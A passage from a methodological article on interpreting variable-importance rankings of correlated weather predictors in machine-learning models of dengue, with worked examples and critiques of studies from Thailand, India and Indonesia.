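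Shuffling the temperatures together and scoring them as a group shows whether the towns' rankings differ in more than the order of near-identical predictors. If the temperatures within each town have a correlation of 0.9, the group scores 93 in Town A and 122 in Town B. Humidity scores 5 in both towns, so temperature ranks first in each, and only the order within the temperature group differs.

Finally, the analyst can test each town's model on the other town's data and recalculate the importance scores. The table shows the results for Towns A and B.

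| Model trained in | Weather from | Score of minimum | Score of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | Town A | 32 | 18 |
| Town A | Town B | 18 | 50 |
| Town B | Town A | 32 | 18 |
| Town B | Town B | 18 | 50 |

The ranking changes with the weather but not when only the model changes, so the towns' rankings differ because of their weather. If maximum temperature had twice the effect in Town B, the model trained there would give scores of 32 and 72 on Town A's weather, and maximum temperature would rank first in both towns.

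The analyst can also test each model in the other town and compare its accuracy with that of the local model. To keep the comparison fair, the local model should be tested on years it was not trained on. The analyst should adjust for differences in population and use only weather that occurs in both towns, since a forest extrapolates poorly.

If models trained in each town predict the disease well in the other, this suggests that the towns respond similarly, but poor accuracy has more than one explanation. Suppose only maximum temperature affects the disease, and the model from the first town uses minimum temperature as a substitute. If both temperatures have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 there, the model captures 90% of the variation that the maximum causes. In a second town where the correlation is 0.6, the same model captures only 24%, even though the disease responds to temperature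 in the same way. Retraining the first town's model without minimum temperature would reveal this, because the new model would work equally well in both towns.

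## What a ranking can show about the model, the data and the causes

Researchers who find that minimum temperature ranks first could use the result to support three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that their model relies on minimum temperature, that minimum temperature adds information the other predictors lack, or that warmer nights cause more disease.

| Claim | Scores that bear on it | What else it needs |
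|---|---|---|
| This model relies on minimum temperature | Permutation importance, independent SHAP values | A check that impossible weather did not produce the score |
| Minimum temperature adds information | Conditional and drop-column importance | A list of the other predictors, and an interval for the score |
| Changing minimum temperature changes the outcome | None on its own | An experiment, or data on everything else that could explain the link |

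### Reliance and added information

A model's reliance on minimum temperature is a fact about that model only, since an equally accurate one may rely on maximum temperature instead. "Reliance" can also mean two things. Flora, Potvin and colleagues distinguish them in *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* as a predictor's contribution to a model's output, which SHAP values measure, and its contribution to the quality of that output, which permutation importance measures.

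An analyst usually has to fit another model to find out whether minimum temperature adds information. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommend this approach in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019).

One way to do this comes from Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*. They studied about 60,000 kidney transplants, where a forest ranked donor organ quality second among the predictors of survival. But US allocation rules tend to give better organs to patients with a better outlook, so organ quality might have borrowed its importance from the patient's age or health. Applied to minimum temperature, their method has three steps:

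1. Predict minimum temperature from all the other predictors, and keep the part that they cannot explain.
2. Train a new forest with this remainder in place of minimum temperature.
3. Compare the permutation importance of the remainder with the original score.

If the score falls, some of minimum temperature's importance came from its correlation with other predictors. If the score stays above zero, minimum temperature also adds information that those predictors don't. In the running example, the score would fall from 0.125 to 0.018. To judge whether such differences could be due to chance, Wies and colleagues repeat the calculation on random subsamples of the data. They warn that the method cannot show which of several predictors is best, because each result depends on which other predictors are in the model.

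### When the calendar explains the link

A confounder is something related to both a predictor and the outcome that creates a misleading link between them. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* (Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of hospitals with clean floors. These hospitals might diagnose patients more accurately, but only because well-run hospitals have both clean floors and well-trained staff.

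The season is the most common confounder for weather. Suppose a disease spreads in schools, with 50 cases a week in term and 20 a week in the holidays. Temperature has no effect, but most of the holidays fall in the cool season.

| | Weeks in term | Weeks in holidays | Average cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm nights | 90 | 10 | 47 |
| Cool nights | 30 | 70 | 29 |

A model without the school calendar would predict 47 cases for weeks with warm nights and 29 for the rest. Minimum temperature would explain 38% of the variance, with an impurity score of 81, a drop-column score of 81 and a permutation score of 162. These scores are all correct, and minimum temperature adds information to this model, but warming every night by 3 °C would not cause any extra cases.

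No importance score could reveal this, because every score is calculated from the data and the model's predictions. If the analyst did not record school terms, the data would look the same as if warm nights themselves caused 18 extra cases. Adding the school calendar would reduce minimum temperature's drop-column score to zero. But rain may follow the same calendar, so an analyst who added school terms and left out rain could still attribute an effect of rain to temperature.

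Smooth seasonal cycles have the same effect. Suppose the season accounts for 80% of the variance in minimum temperature and 50% of the variance in cases, and the two cycles have the same shape and peak together. The correlation between minimum temperature and cases is then √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63, even if the rest of their variation is uncorrelated.

Subtracting each calendar week's long-term average from both would reduce this correlation to zero. The analyst would then be testing whether unusually warm Junes have more disease than other Junes. School terms cannot explain that difference if they fall in the same weeks every year, but rain still could, because a warm June may also be dry. The subtraction also discards 80% of the variance in temperature, along with any real effect that follows the seasons, so the analyst needs a longer record.

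A low score does not rule out a causal effect either. Suppose warm nights increase the number of mosquitoes, which increases cases. Boulesteix and colleagues call a variable in the middle of such a chain a mediator. If a one standard deviation rise in minimum temperature raises mosquito numbers by 0.8 standard deviations, and a one standard deviation rise in mosquito numbers raises cases by 0.6 standard deviations, the total effect of minimum temperature on cases is 0.48 standard deviations. But in a well-fitted model that includes mosquito numbers, minimum temperature would have a permutation score of zero, because it adds no information about cases once mosquito numbers are known.

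### Dengue in Thailand

In *Machine learning reveals temperature as a key predictor of dengue risk*, Suttirat, Chadsuthi and colleagues (2026) studied monthly cases of dengue haemorrhagic fever, a severe form of dengue, in Thailand's 77 provinces from 2003 to 2022. They trained XGBoost on 54 predictors to classify each month in each province as high or low risk, divided at the national median of 2.78 cases per 100,000 people. They ranked the predictors by mean absolute SHAP value.

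The previous month's minimum temperature ranked first, the current month's minimum second and the maximum from three months earlier third. Seven of the top ten predictors were related to temperature.

The study provides good evidence that temperature variables as a group help predict dengue risk. Of the 54 predictors, 19 were based on temperature, so a random ranking would put three or four of them in the top ten. When tested on 2017–2019, which it had not trained on, the model had an 80% chance of rating a randomly chosen high-risk month above a low-risk one.

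Two sensitivity checks support the same conclusion. When the researchers added the previous month's risk level as a predictor, temperature remained the leading environmental factor. They also raised the dividing line to 6.08 cases per 100,000, the 75th percentile, and six of the top ten predictors were still related to temperature.

Counting places in the top ten is a rough way to compare groups. The top ten predictors had 58% of the total importance, so the other 44 shared 42%. Twelve of the 54 predictors described rain, and the highest of these ranked 11th, but together they could matter more than their separate ranks suggest. A group score would show whether they do, but *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) warns that larger groups tend to score higher and suggests dividing by the number of predictors. For near-copies, this division brings back the original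 problem. In the running example, the temperature group's SHAP score would fall from 0.58 to 0.19, below humidity's 0.32. Reporting the group's total score along with its size is safer.

The seven temperature predictors also measure different things. Four describe a whole year: the minimum of the coldest month, the size of the seasonal cycle, the average daily range, and the daily range as a percentage of the annual range. The last three measure how much temperature varies, not how warm it is. Because all four change only once a year, they may also help the model tell provinces apart, as in the example of pooled towns. Suttirat and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's accuracy may come from recognising provinces where risk is consistently high or low.

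The evidence that minimum temperature matters most is much weaker. The researchers describe both sensitivity checks in terms of temperature as a group and do not say whether minimum temperature still ranked above maximum temperature. They write that XGBoost "effectively handled" the correlations between the temperature variables, which may be true of its predictions but not of its rankings. They averaged the accuracy of their candidate models over ten random seeds. Ranking the predictors for each seed would have given a first indication of whether the order was stable.

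The researchers also did not remove the seasonal cycle, because XGBoost does not require it. This is reasonable for prediction, but it means the season could explain the ranking. June, July and August account for 42% of cases, and cases peak in July. Three months before July is April, usually Thailand's hottest month, so the lagged maximum may rank third partly because it marks the time of year.

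The study cites laboratory evidence that does not depend on the ranking. In an experiment published in 1987, Watts and colleagues let mosquitoes feed on infected monkeys, kept the mosquitoes at constant temperatures between 20 and 35 °C, and then let them bite healthy monkeys. At 20 °C, the virus did not reach the mosquitoes' salivary glands within 25 days. At 24 and 26 °C, it eventually did, but the mosquitoes did not transmit it. They transmitted it only at 30 °C and above. This took 12 days at 30 °C with a high dose of virus, and 7 days at 32 and 35 °C.

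Because the researchers set the temperature, neither season nor rain can explain these results. They are strong evidence that temperature affects transmission. But the researchers kept the temperatures constant, so the experiment cannot show whether night temperatures matter more than daytime temperatures.

Laboratory temperature thresholds are hard to compare with monthly minimums. In the Thai model, the previous month's minimum temperature began to raise the predicted risk at about 21 °C. Suttirat and colleagues note that mosquitoes bite less and die sooner below roughly that temperature. But a month with an average minimum of 21 °C can have afternoons above 30 °C, while a mosquito kept at 21 °C in a laboratory never gets any warmer.

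The researchers also suggest that climate change may expand the areas suitable for dengue "primarily through elevated minimum temperatures". Neither the ranking nor the experiment supports a causal claim specific to night-time temperatures. The researchers are more careful about the fourth-ranked predictor, provincial economic output, which they caution is not a pure measure of urbanisation because it also reflects population density, health care and the reporting of cases. Minimum temperature needs a similar caution, since it also reflects moisture and the time of year.

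### What importance percentages mean

Many studies report importance as percentages, which usually add up to 100 however well or badly the model predicts. They are therefore not shares of the variation in disease, though they are easy to mistake for them.

In *Dengue dynamics, predictions, and future increase under changing monsoon climate in India*, Sophia, Roxy and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on weekly dengue deaths in Pune from 2005 to 2014 and tested it on 2004 and 2015. Mean temperature received 41% of the importance, rainfall 29%, relative humidity 20%, and two measures of wet and dry spells in the monsoon 7% and 3%.

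They take the first figure to mean that "41% of the model's prediction skill is driven by mean temperature". But skill is how well the model predicts new data, and a forest's built-in importance scores normally come from its training data. To measure temperature's share of the skill, they would have to retrain the forest without temperature and compare the results for 2004 and 2015.

The 41% is also not a share of the variation in deaths. The predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with actual deaths in the test years, which corresponds to 59% of the variance. Even if 41% of that were attributable to temperature, its share of the total would be only 24%.

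The Pune study avoided splitting temperature's importance among closely related measures. The researchers also considered minimum temperature, maximum temperature and the daily range, but kept only one predictor when several were highly correlated. The 41% is therefore closer to a score for temperature as a group, and it does not show that the mean matters more than the minimum. Rain and its variability together received 39%, only two percentage points less than temperature.

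Seasonality is a concern here too. The researchers used temperature from 20 weeks (140 days) earlier because that lag had the highest correlation with deaths, at 0.38. However, they estimate that the steps from mosquito breeding to a death take 8 to 73 days. They suggest that effects could build up over several generations of mosquitoes, which is possible, but the lag may also just line up the yearly cycles of temperature and deaths.

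The study then uses the forest to project increases in dengue deaths of 12–112% during this century, depending on the period and on greenhouse gas emissions. These projections treat temperature as a cause, because they assume that deaths will change when temperature does. Evidence for this has to come from mosquito biology, because the 41% would be the same if temperature only indicated the season.

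Satoto, Pascawati and colleagues (2026) found a different order in Yogyakarta, Indonesia (*AI-based prediction of dengue incidence using climatic, environmental, and socio-demographic factors*). They trained a random forest on monthly dengue cases in five districts from 2017 to 2021. The previous month's rainfall received 25.8% of the importance, mean temperature 21.4% and humidity 13.2%. The forest explained 86% of the variance in 2022.

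Several choices in the study could have affected this order:

- **Lags.** The researchers included rainfall from one, two and three months earlier but only current temperature and humidity, so the ranking cannot show whether past rain matters more than past warmth.
- **Weather data.** They averaged three weather stations and used the same values for all five districts. The 300 training observations therefore contain only 60 different months of weather. The land-use variables change once a year and have at most 25 different values each, so weather offers more possible splits, which impurity importance favours.
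- **Missing predictors.** The published percentages cover nine predictors and already add up to 100. The methods section lists others, including current rainfall and the two longer rainfall lags, and the study does not explain what happened to their scores.
- **Overlap.** The study labels its predictors as having "no multicollinearity" because a standard measure of overlap was below 5 for each of them. But the value for mean temperature, 2.73, means that the other predictors explain 63% of its variance.

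Satoto and colleagues state that the percentages are not "causal effect sizes". Yet in their discussion they treat the ranking as further evidence that weather-driven mosquito ecology "strongly governs" seasonal dengue. Cases peak between February and April, during the monsoon, so rain, humidity and anything else that follows the calendar could produce a similar ranking. They mention a seasonal baseline but did not test one. If a forecast based only on each month's past average had performed almost as well as the forest, the weather data would have improved the predictions little beyond what the month alone provided.

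Rain ranks first in Yogyakarta, second in Pune and 11th in Thailand, while the most trusted predictors in the Manila study were humidity and maximum temperature. These studies differ in their outcomes, lags, predictors and importance scores, so their different rankings are weak evidence that dengue responds to weather differently in each place.

### When any of several predictors will do

Forecasters often do not need to know which temperature variable causes disease. Minimum temperature is useful if it predicts next month's cases, even when it only stands in for maximum temperature, humidity or the season. Whatever the reason rainfall ranked first in the Yogyakarta model, the model predicted 82% of high-case months one month ahead, and 69% of its alerts were correct.

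Boulesteix and colleagues similarly say that a high standard permutation importance score for a correlated predictor with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance.

Marginal scores, which ignore the other predictors, are useful for screening, where a researcher wants a shortlist for further study. In the running example, screening by drop-column scores could discard all three temperatures, including any that are real causes. A marginal ranking would keep them, though the shortlist would then include some near-copies that have no effect.

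Permutation importance does not reliably show how well a predictor performs on its own (its marginal score), because the importance can also fall when near-copies of that predictor are added to the model. A researcher who wants a marginal ranking can fit a separate model for each predictor and compare the models' accuracy on new data.

Even forecasts depend on the relationships in the data continuing to hold. The Thai model predicted 464 high-risk province-months for 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but only 7 occurred. Suttirat and colleagues attribute the gap to restrictions on movement and to fewer people seeking care or being diagnosed, none of which the model included. Using one temperature variable in place of another adds a further risk, because the forecasts will get worse if the correlation between the two variables changes.

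### Guidance from atmospheric scientists

*Making the black box more transparent* (McGovern, Lagerquist and colleagues, 2019) introduced meteorologists to methods for interpreting machine-learning models. Later papers cite it for multi-pass permutation importance, which is now common in the field. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (2022) recommends the multi-pass method because shuffling one predictor at a time can mislead when predictors are correlated.

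Multi-pass importance shuffles predictors one after another and leaves each one shuffled. A forward version starts with every predictor shuffled and restores them one at a time. In the running example, restoring the first temperature reduces the error by 0.35, slightly more than the 0.32 from restoring humidity. Restoring the second and third temperatures reduces it by a further 0.24 and 0.13, so each additional temperature helps less. But the forward version starts with random combinations of weather values, so a tree ensemble has to extrapolate even more than usual.

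The tutorial also advises looking for agreement between different models, but models trained on the same few years, as in the Manila study, can share a mistake.

Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of removing correlated predictors before training in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*. They cut the number of predictors from 113 to about 30 or fewer in models that predict severe hail, wind and tornadoes, and from 30 to 11 in a model that predicts whether road surfaces will freeze. Accuracy barely changed, but the spread in the ranks that different methods gave the same predictor shrank by a factor of 2 to 10.

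They also compared how well each method's scores matched the predictors' actual contributions to accuracy. With all the predictors included, SHAP and similar methods generally did better than permutation importance. With the reduced set, ordinary permutation importance did best. So which method works best depends partly on how strongly the predictors are correlated.

Removing predictors makes rankings more consistent, but the remaining temperature variable then represents all those removed, as in Pune. An analyst who wants to keep all the temperature variables can instead score them as a group, as Flora and colleagues demonstrate in their atmospheric science tutorial.

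Flora and colleagues (2022) also found that the less accurate methods still tended to produce plausible rankings. They warn that disagreement between methods can lead to confirmation bias, since researchers may settle on the explanation they already expected. Dengue researchers have good biological reasons to expect temperature to matter, so they can easily accept a ranking with minimum temperature at the top without checking how close maximum temperature came.

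### What to report with a ranking

A paper that ranks overlapping weather predictors should give readers enough information to judge which of the three claims it can support:

- **The score and its settings.** Name the importance measure, the software and the data used for scoring. For SHAP, say which version. For permutation importance, say whether the shuffling was restricted.
- **Every predictor in the model.** List all the lags and derived variables, including those with low scores, and explain how the lags were chosen.
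- **The correlations.** Show them for the predictors actually used, and point out any that can be calculated from others.
- **Accuracy on new years.** Compare the model with a simple forecast based on the time of year, and with one based on recent cases if those would be available to a forecaster.
- **The scores themselves.** Give their sizes as well as their order, with intervals from retraining on resampled years and with different seeds.
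- **A score for each group.** Report all the temperatures together, then what each adds to the rest.

If the paper makes a causal claim, it should also name the likely confounders, say which of them the data include, and include a repeat of the analysis with the seasonal cycle removed. It should present experimental evidence in a separate paragraph from the ranking and state clearly whether that evidence concerns temperature in general or only minimum temperature.
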